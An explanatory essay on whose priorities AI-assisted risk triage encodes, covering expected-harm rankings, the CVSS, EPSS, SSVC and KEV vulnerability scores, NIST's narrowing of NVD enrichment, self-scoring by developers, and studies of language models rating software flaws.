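# Whose priorities an AI triage system encodes when it decides which risks get fixed first

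## What a triage system decides, and where priorities enter

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when there are too many to treat at once. Hospitals do it with patients, and organisations that run software, social networks or AI models now do it with risks, increasingly using AI. An AI triage system takes in findings, such as software flaws, possibly harmful posts or failures of an AI model, and ranks them. Staff or other machines then work down the list until they run out of time, so lower-ranked findings wait and some are never dealt with.

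Several parties influence the order in which risks get fixed. A developer builds the product or model that has the flaws, a vendor sells the triage tool, and a deployer runs the tool and acts on its ranking. A regulator may tell any of them which risks must come first. One company can be developer, vendor and deployer at once. The people whom a low-ranked risk eventually hurts usually have none of these roles.

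### More findings than anyone can fix

Anthropic uses its Claude AI models to search open-source software (whose code anyone may read and reuse) for security flaws, and publishes the totals. In the year to 2 November 2026, the models produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had by then reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers, who look after open-source projects and decide what to fix, had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review. They had patched 629.

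Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to the human work of triaging, reporting and patching them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the same problem for those who receive the reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, where each report takes hours to days to assess and the better reports take longer than the bad ones. Social networks have even more items for each reviewer to handle. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

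When findings exceed review capacity by this much, a team has to review some before others, and it sets priorities even if it refuses to rank the findings. Taking reports as they arrive favours whoever files first and most often. Drawing lots means deciding that a forged bank certificate and a harmless crash deserve the same chance of review.

### One set of facts, several lists

Most rankings draw on three quantities. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, and somebody has to rate it. Reach is the number of people or systems it could touch. Likelihood can mean the probability that a flaw is real or the probability that someone exploits it. Of the flaws that the outside firms reviewed for Anthropic, 94% were real. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help, 14, or 1.3%, had a confirmed attack, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that The Next Web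 reported in July 2026. The samples differ, but surely not enough to explain a gap of that size. A score based on whether flaws are real may therefore rank them quite differently from a score based on whether they are exploited.

Suppose an organisation has four findings and can fix only two. Here, likelihood means the chance that the harm happens if nobody acts, and severity means the harm to each person affected, measured on the organisation's own scale.

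| Finding | Likelihood | Reach (people) | Severity | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flaw that lets attackers take over accounts | 0.2 | 50,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| B: harassment in a small language | 0.9 | 2,000 | 5 | 9,000 |
| C: viral spam | 0.95 | 500,000 | 0.02 | 9,500 |
| D: dangerous advice from a chatbot | 0.05 | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 |

The last column is the product of the other three, and ranking by it puts A and C first. Ranking by severity puts D and B first, with no overlap. A team that wanted to avoid wasting effort on false alarms might rank by likelihood instead, and would fix C and B. Each ranking is defensible, since the first prevents the most harm in total, the second protects the people who would suffer worst, and the third makes the surest use of staff time.

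Better predictions would resolve only some of the disagreement among the three lists. Even if the likelihoods in the table were exactly right, the lists would differ, because one depends on severity alone and the other two use likelihood in different ways. If the organisation knew that all four harms would occur, ranking by total harm would favour A and D (100,000 each, against 10,000 each for B and C), while ranking by severity would still favour D and B. The organisation would still have to choose between A and B by judging whether a moderate harm to 50,000 people outweighs a worse one to 2,000, and better forecasts would not help it decide. If it knew instead that A and D would not occur, as is likely on these numbers, all three lists would select B and C. But an organisation with thousands of confirmed flaws in its queue can't count on foresight ruling out enough of them to end the disagreement.

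The severity column matters as much as the forecasts. Rating harassment at 5.3 instead of 5 would put B ahead of C. People can disagree about such ratings even when nobody has miscounted anything. The United Nations guide for companies on human rights gives the example of damage to land that an indigenous community owns but does not farm. The company may see a small property loss that money can compensate for, while the community may see an injury to its culture and beliefs.

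Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, studied programmes with a fixed number of places and more than one sensible target to predict. On a real health-care dataset, changing the target could alter the selection more than switching between models that predicted a single target almost equally well. The target stands in for the objective, the quantity that a ranking is meant to maximise or minimise. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that specifying an objective "immediately invokes values judgements", partly because it means weighing goals against each other and leaving some out.

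Somebody has to choose what a triage tool shows, and much of that choosing happens before any score exists. A vendor might still answer that its tool supplies the facts and leaves the values to the customer. In a similar debate in the philosophy of science, Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin held that scientists need not weigh the consequences of being wrong, and McMullin left that job to those who apply the science. Douglas replies in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that researchers risk error long before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method or decide which data to trust, and that the people who use the result never see those choices. Douglas's argument is more convincing for triage, but the vendor's answer has some practical merit, since a tool that shows likelihood and severity in separate columns leaves its user freer than one that shows a single number.

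### Where somebody chooses

Triage starts with the choice of where to look for risks, which the developer or deployer usually makes. If nobody searches for a risk, it never enters the queue, and the people exposed to it bear the harm. Facebook's owner Meta explained in 2024 that its reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported. Meta said too many of those posts were minor or broke no rule, so its own technology now brings forward what looks most severe or is spreading fast. This probably puts worse material in front of reviewers, but it also moves much of the choice of what to look at from users to the company.

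Next, someone decides what counts as a finding. In open source, the maintainer does this using a threat model, a statement of which attacks the software should withstand. For example, CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) explains that if a program already requires root access (full control of the machine), its ability to take privileged actions is not a vulnerability. Stenberg rates AI tools as great at finding bugs but still weak at handling this sort of context. Sometimes another company screens the findings first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six projects. On social networks, the deployer defines what counts as a violation, within legal limits.

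Scarce capacity can also change the definition. When junk reports piled up, the bug-reporting platform HackerOne advised its customers to refine their scope and submission rules, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. That response is reasonable, but if a tighter scope leaves out some way of using the software, the people who use it that way carry the risk.

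Then comes the score. A vendor or deployer picks the quantity to predict, and because the thing people care about is often hard to measure, a stand-in takes its place. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) warns of models that treat arrests as a reliable measure of crime and so reproduce the bias in the arrest records. Watson-Daniels and colleagues recount a well-known medical case. A health system chose patients for extra care by their predicted medical costs. Black patients in the United States generally incur lower costs at the same level of need, so healthier White patients ranked above sicker Black ones, who bore the harm. A more direct measure of health would have avoided a good deal of the disparity. (Software flaws have standard scores of their own, with their own stand-ins.)

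A triage system acts on scores above a threshold and does nothing about those below it. Moderation systems commonly have two thresholds, as Lykouris and Weng describe. They automatically remove posts that score above the upper one, take no action on posts below the lower one, and send those in between to human review. The deployer mostly sets these thresholds. A lower threshold for removal catches more harmful posts but also takes down more innocent ones, which shifts harm from the targets of abuse to people who did nothing wrong. Douglas examines the same trade-off in animal tests of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. A strict standard of statistical significance yields fewer false alarms about cancer but more missed effects, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors. *Inductive Risk* quotes the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued earlier that how strong evidence must be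 to count as "strong enough" depends on how much a mistake would matter. Any choice of threshold therefore implies a judgment about how much each kind of error matters.

Developers of advanced AI models also have to work with very uncertain probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) judged direct estimates of risk too unreliable to base decisions on. It suggested thresholds for a model's capabilities, set to keep the estimated risk below a limit that someone still has to choose.

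Exceptions override the score, and some are meant to express a value. Laufer and colleagues describe values-driven constraints, which guarantee a minimum standard whatever the objective would favour. If the organisation with four findings reserved one of its two places for anything above severity 50 and filled the other by total harm, it would fix D and A, a pair that none of its three rankings produced. The United Nations has a roughly similar rule for companies that cannot deal with every human-rights harm at once. According to Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, they should begin with the harms that are most severe, or that delay would make impossible to remedy. Viral spam would rank low under that rule, however certain it was. Other exceptions count against a finding. A maintainer may accept that a bug is real but decline to fix it, for instance because the code is hard to reach, which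 leaves the flaw in place for users who do reach it.

How much capacity each queue gets is a budget decision, and it can determine the outcome before anyone compares scores. If the security team gets one of the two fixes and the moderators get the other, A is fixed along with whichever of B and C the moderators prefer, and D is not fixed even at severity 100. Deployers make this decision for their own staff, but in open source hardly anyone makes it, because maintainers can only work the hours they have. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern, so they bear some of the harm, along with the users of unpatched software.

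Finally, the deployer generally decides what counts as success, and that decision affects every earlier choice in the next round. The United Nations guide repeats the adage that "what gets measured gets managed". Anthropic's 94% includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The company calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one, and by that measure about one reported flaw in eight has led to a fix so far. A fall in published totals can also mislead. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (a CVE is the public identifier of a known flaw) notes that a dip in the count often means that people went on holiday or fell ill, not that the internet became safer. A team that counts fixes also has a reason to prefer easy ones, which would hurt people exposed to the flaws that are hard to fix.

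### Three charges that sound alike

Suppose the organisation publishes its list, A and C, and speakers of the small language object that B is no longer on it. What exactly is their complaint?

The system may predict badly. If the true chance of an attack on A is 0.02 rather than 0.2, the expected harm is 2,000 instead of 20,000, and B belongs in the top two. Data on outcomes can show this kind of error, and better modelling can correct it.

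People who disagree with a triage system's ranking may accept every number behind it but dispute its objective. Many people think it is wrong to add up tiny annoyances until they outweigh serious harassment, while others defend doing so because they think everybody's harm should count. Resolving this disagreement requires an argument about what the ranking is for and who gets a say in it, rather than more data.

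Or they may charge that the organisation states one objective and follows another. If it had promised to put the most severe harms first, A and C would be a very odd result, and one would look for what the score really tracks, perhaps revenue or ease of repair. Such a mismatch can arise without bad faith. The health system wanted patients with high needs, but its score ranked them by cost, quite possibly with great accuracy. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) makes this charge testable. Because nobody can observe the ideal target directly, an evaluator compares the score with several acceptable stand-ins and with an outcome it should not predict. Doing well on one acceptable stand-in is not enough, because the same score may also be highly predictive of the forbidden outcome.

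From outside, bad prediction and unusual values can look the same. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) starts from this difficulty, which arises because the researcher sees decisions but not the decision maker's preferences or information. Even a high rank does not prove that the decision maker favours a group. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) examined PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that gave indigenous households priority. Those households gained so much more from the programme than others did that the ranking was consistent with weighting their welfare 11.7% lower. This estimate required experimental data on how much each type of household gained, including types that the programme would have turned away. An outsider looking at a moderation queue will rarely have such data. If B ranks low,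 the deployer might care little about the people who speak that language, or might only expect to do little good by acting.

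## Choosing a score for software flaws

Outsiders can see more of how risks are ranked in software security than in most fields, because the main scores for known flaws are public. A deployer with thousands of unpatched flaws typically sorts them by one of these scores, which measure quite different things.

### What the main systems measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. It comes from FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, and it gives everyone the same score for a flaw, whatever systems they run. An analyst answers eight questions. The first four cover whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. The fifth covers scope, which is whether the damage can cross the flawed component's security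 boundary. The last three cover how badly the attack would harm the secrecy of data (confidentiality, C), its correctness (integrity, I) and the working of the system (availability, A).

FIRST assigns a fixed number to each answer. The version 3 base formula, as Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set it out, combines them as follows, with ISS standing for the impact sub-score:

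- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × ISS if the scope is unchanged, or 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ if it changes
- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability if the scope is unchanged, or 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) if it changes, with a cap of 10 and rounding up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0.

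A flaw that anyone can easily exploit over a network, with no account and no help from a user, has an Exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. If the attacker gains total control, C, I and A are each 0.56, so ISS is 0.915 and Impact is 5.87. The base score is then 9.8, which is critical (9.0 or more). If the attack needs a user to click something, the last Exploitability factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the base score falls to 8.8, which is high (7.0 to 8.9).

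FIRST calls the result severity, but only the Impact part measures how bad the harm would be, while Exploitability measures how easy the attack is. The Impact part also contains value judgments. A flaw that only shuts the system down scores 7.5, and so does one that only leaks all its data. A shop that stores card numbers would probably worry more about the leak, and a power station about the shutdown. The base score also ignores the number of users, so a flaw in a program with fifty users can score the same as one in a program with fifty million. A deployer can adjust the score for its own circumstances with optional "environmental" metrics, but it has to work them out itself.

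FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The model uses the flaw's age, the software's vendor, keywords in the description, online mentions, published attack code and attacks that sensors have recorded. It has less data on places with few sensors. FIRST recalculates the scores daily. They serve defenders who want to focus on flaws that attackers are likely to use, but they don't measure how much damage an attack would do. Anyone can download the scores, but FIRST does not share the underlying data or the model.

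Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019. An analyst works through a decision tree to reach a recommended action, and each role has its own tree. Suppliers, who develop the software, decide how urgently to produce a patch, based partly on the effect on customers. Deployers decide how soon to install it, given how exposed their systems are and what the business would lose. Coordinators, such as national response teams, decide whether to alert the public. The same flaw can therefore be urgent for one role and routine for another.

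The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own version of the SSVC tree. An analyst checks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether it gives partial or total control. The analyst then rates "mission and well-being" as high if an essential function depends on the system or if the harm to the public would be irreversible, low if both concerns are minimal, and medium otherwise. The result is one of four labels, in order of increasing urgency: Track (no action now), Track\*, Attend, and Act (fix as soon as possible). Of these systems, SSVC makes value judgments most explicit, because somebody has to state in words what is essential and whose well-being counts.

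CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix anything on it, and CISA recommends that everyone else fix those flaws first too. In August 2023 the list had 984 entries, about 0.5% of all CVEs. A listing is more solid than a forecast because it rests on evidence of an attack, but this also means a flaw can't be listed until someone has been attacked. Hellsten and colleagues add that a dangerous flaw may stay off the list because the developer has not acknowledged it or has no patch. Some of them work for Lockheed Martin, which owns a competing score called IronMiner, but their point seems fair.

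### How far the scores disagree

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compares four systems on the same 600 flaws, which Microsoft disclosed in its monthly patch releases from April to July 2024. The systems are CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic score that combines a neural network's analysis of the flaw's description with the product's history of attacks. (Microsoft has an unrelated rating of the same name.) A security team worked through CISA's SSVC tree three times for every flaw, once each with the mission judgment set to low, medium and high.

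Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems, not many more than the two or three that random lists of roughly the same lengths would share. Four random lists of exactly 100, drawn from 600 flaws, would share fewer than one on average, but ties made some of the study's lists much longer. The top 20 by CVSS, for example, ran to 198 flaws because so many had the same score.

The systems would also create very different amounts of work. The researchers divided each numerical scale into ten bands and counted the flaws in the three highest bands that contained any. More than half of the 600 flaws fell in those bands under CVSS, but only four did under EPSS. A team that followed CVSS would barely have narrowed its list, while one that followed EPSS could have finished quickly but might have missed nearly every flaw that mattered.

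Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in the KEV catalogue, and they show how much rides on the mission judgment in SSVC.

| Mission and well-being | Track | Attend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Attackers were using all 13 flaws, but for five of them the advice ranged from no action now to fixing as soon as possible, depending only on how important the analyst considered the system and the people who relied on it. The decision tree should work this way, since the same attack does more harm in some places than in others. But it also lets an organisation clear its urgent queue by rating its own mission as less important.

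EPSS did badly on the same 13. Nine had scores below 0.1, three had no score yet, and one scored above 0.7. CVSS rated 12 of them at 7 or more, but it rated more than half of all the flaws that high, so a high rating did little to distinguish them from the rest.

Thirteen is a small number, but the researchers also checked EPSS against all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue. They used each flaw's score at the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024, excluding any from after the flaw was listed. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had ever reached 0.5 before listing, and 102 (8.3%) had reached 0.9. Another 275 (22.4%) had never had a score. Leaving those out raises the share that reached 0.5 to about 26%.

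Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS is unreliable as a predictor on its own. The missing scores are a real problem, since flaws without a score can't be ranked. But the 0.5 threshold is a harsh test, because exploitation is rare and a good forecast of a rare event seldom exceeds one half. For ranking, it matters more whether the exploited flaws scored higher than the others, and a score of 0.08 might well have put a flaw near the top. Monthly readings could also miss a rise in the last days before an attack became known. The study is therefore good evidence against waiting for EPSS to reach 50%, but much weaker evidence against using it to decide what to look at first.

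Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the scores in a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and a number representing the SSVC label, but Koscinski and colleagues warn that averaging may amplify noise. Someone would also have to choose the weights, which adds another judgment to those already in the individual scores, even though the combined score can look more neutral than they do. CVSS runs to 10 and EPSS only to 1, so with equal weights EPSS would barely affect the order unless someone rescaled it first.

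### Flaws that are hard to turn into money

Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner on a simplified reconstruction of a Ukrainian power company's network. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the electricity to up to 225,000 customers in Ukraine for about three hours, in what many regard as the first confirmed power cut caused by a cyberattack. The company's exact set-up was never made public, so the researchers worked from reports of the incident. Their network had 12 systems running 27 software products, with 659 records of flaws in them.

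EPSS and IronMiner, which both track exploitation, ranked the flaws fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical order). Both correlated only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC correlated only weakly with any of the other three. For 113 flaws scored under both CVSS version 2 and version 3, the two scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by 5.7 at most, although the flaws themselves had not changed.

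The researchers used SSVC's coordinator tree, which is for deciding when to alert others, and it labelled 621 of the 659 records Track, the lowest priority. That is surprising for a network whose failure causes a regional blackout. A power company choosing what to patch would use the deployer's tree and might get a different answer.

EPSS scores were mostly low as well, with half the records at 0.04 or below. Hellsten and colleagues attribute this to criminals who want money having little interest in substation devices, because breaking into them is hard to turn into cash. They did not test this explanation, and their published statistics pool the substation devices with everything else on the network. The explanation is still plausible, and it points to a serious problem. The people who attacked the Ukrainian grid were trying to disrupt it. If attackers who want money dominate the data EPSS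 learns from, a power company that sorts by EPSS is in effect adopting those attackers' priorities, even though the most dangerous threats to it may come from people with other goals.

The 30-day window makes these flaws look smaller still. To convert a score p to a year, the researchers used this formula:

Probability over a year = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

With an EPSS of 1%, this gives 1 − 0.99^12.17, or about 11.5%. The calculation assumes that the score stays constant all year, so a flaw not yet attacked faces the same 1% chance in each new 30-day period. Hellsten and colleagues call this assumption naive. They cite Tan and colleagues, who found that the EPSS scores of 677 flaws changed each day on average, and that rises were more than three times as common as falls. The true figure for the year could therefore be higher, although these counts do not show how large the changes were.

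If a team sorts by EPSS alone, converting the 30-day scores to one-year scores doesn't change the order. The order can change once the team also counts harm. Suppose flaw X has a score of 1% and would cause 100 units of harm, while flaw Y has a score of 50% and would cause 10. Over 30 days, the expected harm is 1 from X and 5 from Y, so Y comes first. Over a year, it is 11.5 from X and about 10 from Y, so X comes first. The right window depends on how long a flaw will stay open if nobody fixes it now. A firm that patches everything next month can reasonably use 30 days, but old software stays on industrial networks for years. A 30-day default suits organisations that patch quickly, but it moves unlikely, severe risks down the list for those that cannot.

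### What the US database no longer analyses in full

All these systems need data about each flaw, and much of it comes from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. The database copies in each new CVE within about an hour. Analysts then "enrich" the record with a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security tools use that list to find which of a deployer's machines have the flaw.

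NIST used to aim to do this for every CVE. In a notice of 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would now do so only for those that meet certain criteria. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out three groups:

- flaws in the KEV catalogue, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day of listing
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" under a 2021 executive order, which covers software that runs with elevated privileges, has direct access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data or industrial equipment, or performs a function critical to trust

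Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) gives operating systems and identity systems as examples of critical software.

NIST's stated reason is volume. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quoted a forecast by Cisco's Jerry Gamblin of 70,135 CVEs for the whole year. The count passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026). At its record 2025 pace, NIST could enrich well under half of them.

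Lapsed contracts and lost funding also contributed to the backlog, along with volume. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when NIST let a contract for analysts lapse and the work nearly stopped. CISA had also not renewed its contribution of nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025, and the inspectors found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database. NIST accepted their recommendations but objected that the inspectors had left out a cut of roughly $20 million to its laboratory budget. Either way, decisions about contracts and budgets helped determine whose software gets analysed.

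A CVE outside the three groups still appears in the database, with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that NIST may either consider such a flaw out of scope or lack the resources to prioritise it. NIST also moved its backlog of flaws from before 1 March 2026 into this category. Anyone can email the database's staff to request analysis of a flaw. The staff review requests and schedule the work "as resources allow".

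Outsiders cannot easily tell how many flaws this affects. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, tracked the public count of Not Scheduled flaws, which fell from 123,755 on 15 April to 46,788 on 7 May with no sign of where the rest had gone. Jericho is close to a rival database, VulnDB, and the fall may have a routine explanation. NIST had said that it would move flaws it had deferred in 2025 to another category in batches, and the count did fall in steps of just under 20,000. Jericho's stronger complaint is that NIST has not published an exact list of the products it covers, so a deployer cannot look up in advance whether its software is included.

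### Who loses from the change

A new flaw in a booking system used by a few hundred dental clinics in Thailand would be Not Scheduled, because no federal agency runs the system, it probably isn't critical software in the order's sense, and nobody has reported an attack on it. The clinics might still find a severity score, since CISA scores flaws that arrive without one. They would more likely lack a list of the affected versions. CISA stopped producing those lists in December 2024, partly because they took so long, which left NIST as the only government source. Without a list, an automated scanner may never alert a clinic to the flaw.

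Large companies can buy commercial data or have their own analysts do the work, but small ones often can't. Niche software often has too few users for commercial databases to cover it. Organisations outside the United States also rely on the NIST database. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, reported the policy change within a week in *NIST Adjusts Vulnerability Database Policy to Focus on High-Risk Threats* (2026). Foreign users benefit from the change only if their software is also used by the US government, is critical, or is already under attack.

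NIST concedes that flaws outside the three groups may do significant damage to the systems they affect, but argues that "they generally do not present the same level of systemic risk". It also admits that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, so it takes requests.

This is a reasonable defence of two of the groups. A flaw in an operating system can spread harm through everything that runs on it, and a flaw under attack is already hurting someone. The defence is less convincing for software that the federal government uses. Government use may be a rough guide to how widely software is used, but a program in one federal office can qualify while a payroll program in ten thousand small firms does not. That group better fits NIST's stated aim of covering flaws with the most potential impact on "the nation's cybersecurity". Bishop Fox, a security firm, says the new approach does put government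 systems first. That may be proper for a database that American taxpayers fund, but it is a different aim from reducing harm to everyone who uses the data, and the phrase "systemic risk" somewhat obscures the difference.

Letting organisations request an analysis helps less than it might, because a clinic must first know that the flaw exists and that its own software has it, which is largely what it would have learned from the analysis. Requests will tend to come from organisations with security staff who read CVE lists.

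A US law requires NIST's director to assign "severity metrics" to flaws in open-source software. On 23 April 2026, eight days after the notice, NIST's lawyers accepted the inspectors' recommendation to cut back on scoring. But they objected that the draft report had left out this legal duty and had estimated what NIST would save if it stopped scoring altogether. In technical comments on the same draft, NIST conceded that the law may not require a new calculation for every flaw, and the inspectors agreed.

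NIST may change the rules again. In August 2026 it asked the public 30 questions about rebuilding the database around automation and AI (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The questions include whether today's severity scores are still good enough (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). Comments closed on 13 October.

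### Developers scoring their own flaws

The April notice also ended NIST's routine scoring of flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored. Until then, NIST aimed to score every flaw itself. Many of the submitting organisations develop the flawed software. Microsoft's security team, for instance, supplied all 600 CVSS scores in the study by Koscinski and colleagues. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVEs were including scores.

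A developer knows its own code and may have information that outsiders lack, so its score could well be more accurate than theirs. But it also has an interest in the result, because a low score spares it embarrassment and emergency work, although a high one can help get customers to install a patch. NIST told the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General that submitters might provide biased scores but produced no evidence that they do. The inspectors concluded that NIST's analysts should spend their time on something else when a score already exists.

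The inspectors had also tested how consistent CVSS is. Three of their cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of 72 flaws, with two of them scoring each flaw independently. They managed to analyse 69, and the two specialists gave identical answers to the CVSS questions for only eight of those, or 12%. An AI model was similarly inconsistent. The test is strict, since a single different answer counts as a disagreement even if the final scores are close. NIST also replied that its own analysts have months of training and double-check every score. But Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, which found that ratings differed between people and that the same person's ratings changed over time.

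The inspectors took this inconsistency as a reason to drop the second score, but it could equally be a reason to keep it. If honest scorers disagree this much, nobody can tell from a single flaw whether a developer's score is biased. Over hundreds of flaws, honest disagreement should roughly cancel out, while a habit of scoring low would not, so one could look for bias by comparing a developer's scores with independent scores for the same flaws. The inspectors compared their own staff with one another, which cannot show whether developers are biased. With fewer second scores from NIST, there will be less data for comparing developers' scores with independent ones.

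NIST staff may still supply their own score if they notice, while doing other work on a record, that the existing score does not fit the CVSS rules or the public facts. They do no such work on flaws marked Not Scheduled, so the developer's score will normally stand unless a user writes in to question it.

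## Having a language model rank the flaws

As NIST scores fewer flaws itself, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can do some of the work. It reads the available text about a flaw, such as a database entry, a researcher's report or the code. When prompted, it answers the questions in CVSS or an SSVC tree, and ordinary software can turn the answers into a score or a label. The model can also find duplicate reports of the same bug, and the software then sorts what remains.

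Some tools divide this work among several AI agents. Microsoft's MDASH has separate agents for scanning code, debating whether a suspected flaw is real, validating it, removing duplicates and building a working attack, according to InfoQ (2026). Any stage after the scan can discard a finding, so whoever writes the agents' instructions helps decide which findings reach the maintainer.

Researchers have studied how well models rate flaws more than how well they rank them. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies. Nine covered severity ratings and seven covered what to fix first. None tested the models' explanations on human analysts, which is a serious omission, since a busy analyst may well accept a rating because the explanation sounds right. Ullah and colleagues recommend that models gather evidence and analysts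 continue to make the decisions.

### Tests of the ratings

In *Prompting the Priorities*, an early experiment, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) gave 384 known flaws to four models: ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek R1. They tried twelve prompting methods, such as giving worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered the four questions in CISA's SSVC tree, and a program turned the answers into a label from Track to Act.

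The researchers used CISA's own answers as the key for every question except the one on mission and well-being, where the answer depends on the organisation. For that question, they described a power plant, a supermarket or a leisure centre in the prompt, and counted "high" as correct for the power plant, "medium" for the supermarket and "low" for the leisure centre.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

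F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches. Gemini did best overall. Its top scores were 0.79 for exploitation, 0.66 for automation, 0.65 for how much control the attacker gains and only 0.43 for mission and well-being, the question most directly about whose welfare is at stake. Some of the gap on mission and well-being may reflect reasonable disagreement. The researchers had decided that a leisure centre has little to lose, so they would have marked a model wrong for giving weight to members' payment details.

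The final labels were worse than these scores suggest. In the power-plant scenario, their agreement with the key was between 0.06 and 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Even with partial credit for near misses, only DeepSeek reached a level that the researchers call fair. All four models tended to overstate urgency, so a team that followed their labels would have treated far too many flaws as emergencies. Some models put more flaws in Attend and Act than in the two lower categories combined, although most belonged in Track.

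Al Haddad and colleagues picked these models partly because they were cheap, and current models are much stronger, so the exact scores are a poor guide to today's tools. In a follow-up, *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues found a problem that might last longer, which is that three of the models tended to do better on flaws that became public after their training data ended. They suggest that early assessments in the training data, which analysts later revised, misled the models. The newer flaws might also have been easier to classify.

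Real reports are harder to score than database entries because the people who write them have something to gain. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. The developer and the reporter had agreed on a CVSS score for each report. The best combination of model and prompt put 49.58% of the reports in the right severity band, compared with 39.17% for always answering "medium". Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

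Feng and colleagues examined four reports to see why. One described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that the attacker could then plant login keys. CVSS counts only the harm that a report substantiates, and this one did not show that any data was exposed, so the agreed rating for loss of secrecy was "none". Every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high". Models also tended to assume the worst when details were missing. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious harm is enough to support a high score, while a low score requires evidence that no such route exists, which reports rarely include.

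Overrating every flaw by the same amount would not change the order, but a model's errors depend partly on how each report is written. Reporters on bug bounty platforms usually earn more for more severe flaws, so a triage system that accepts their descriptions without checking gives some weight to their financial interest. It could rank a dull but accurate report below a dramatic one about a less severe flaw.

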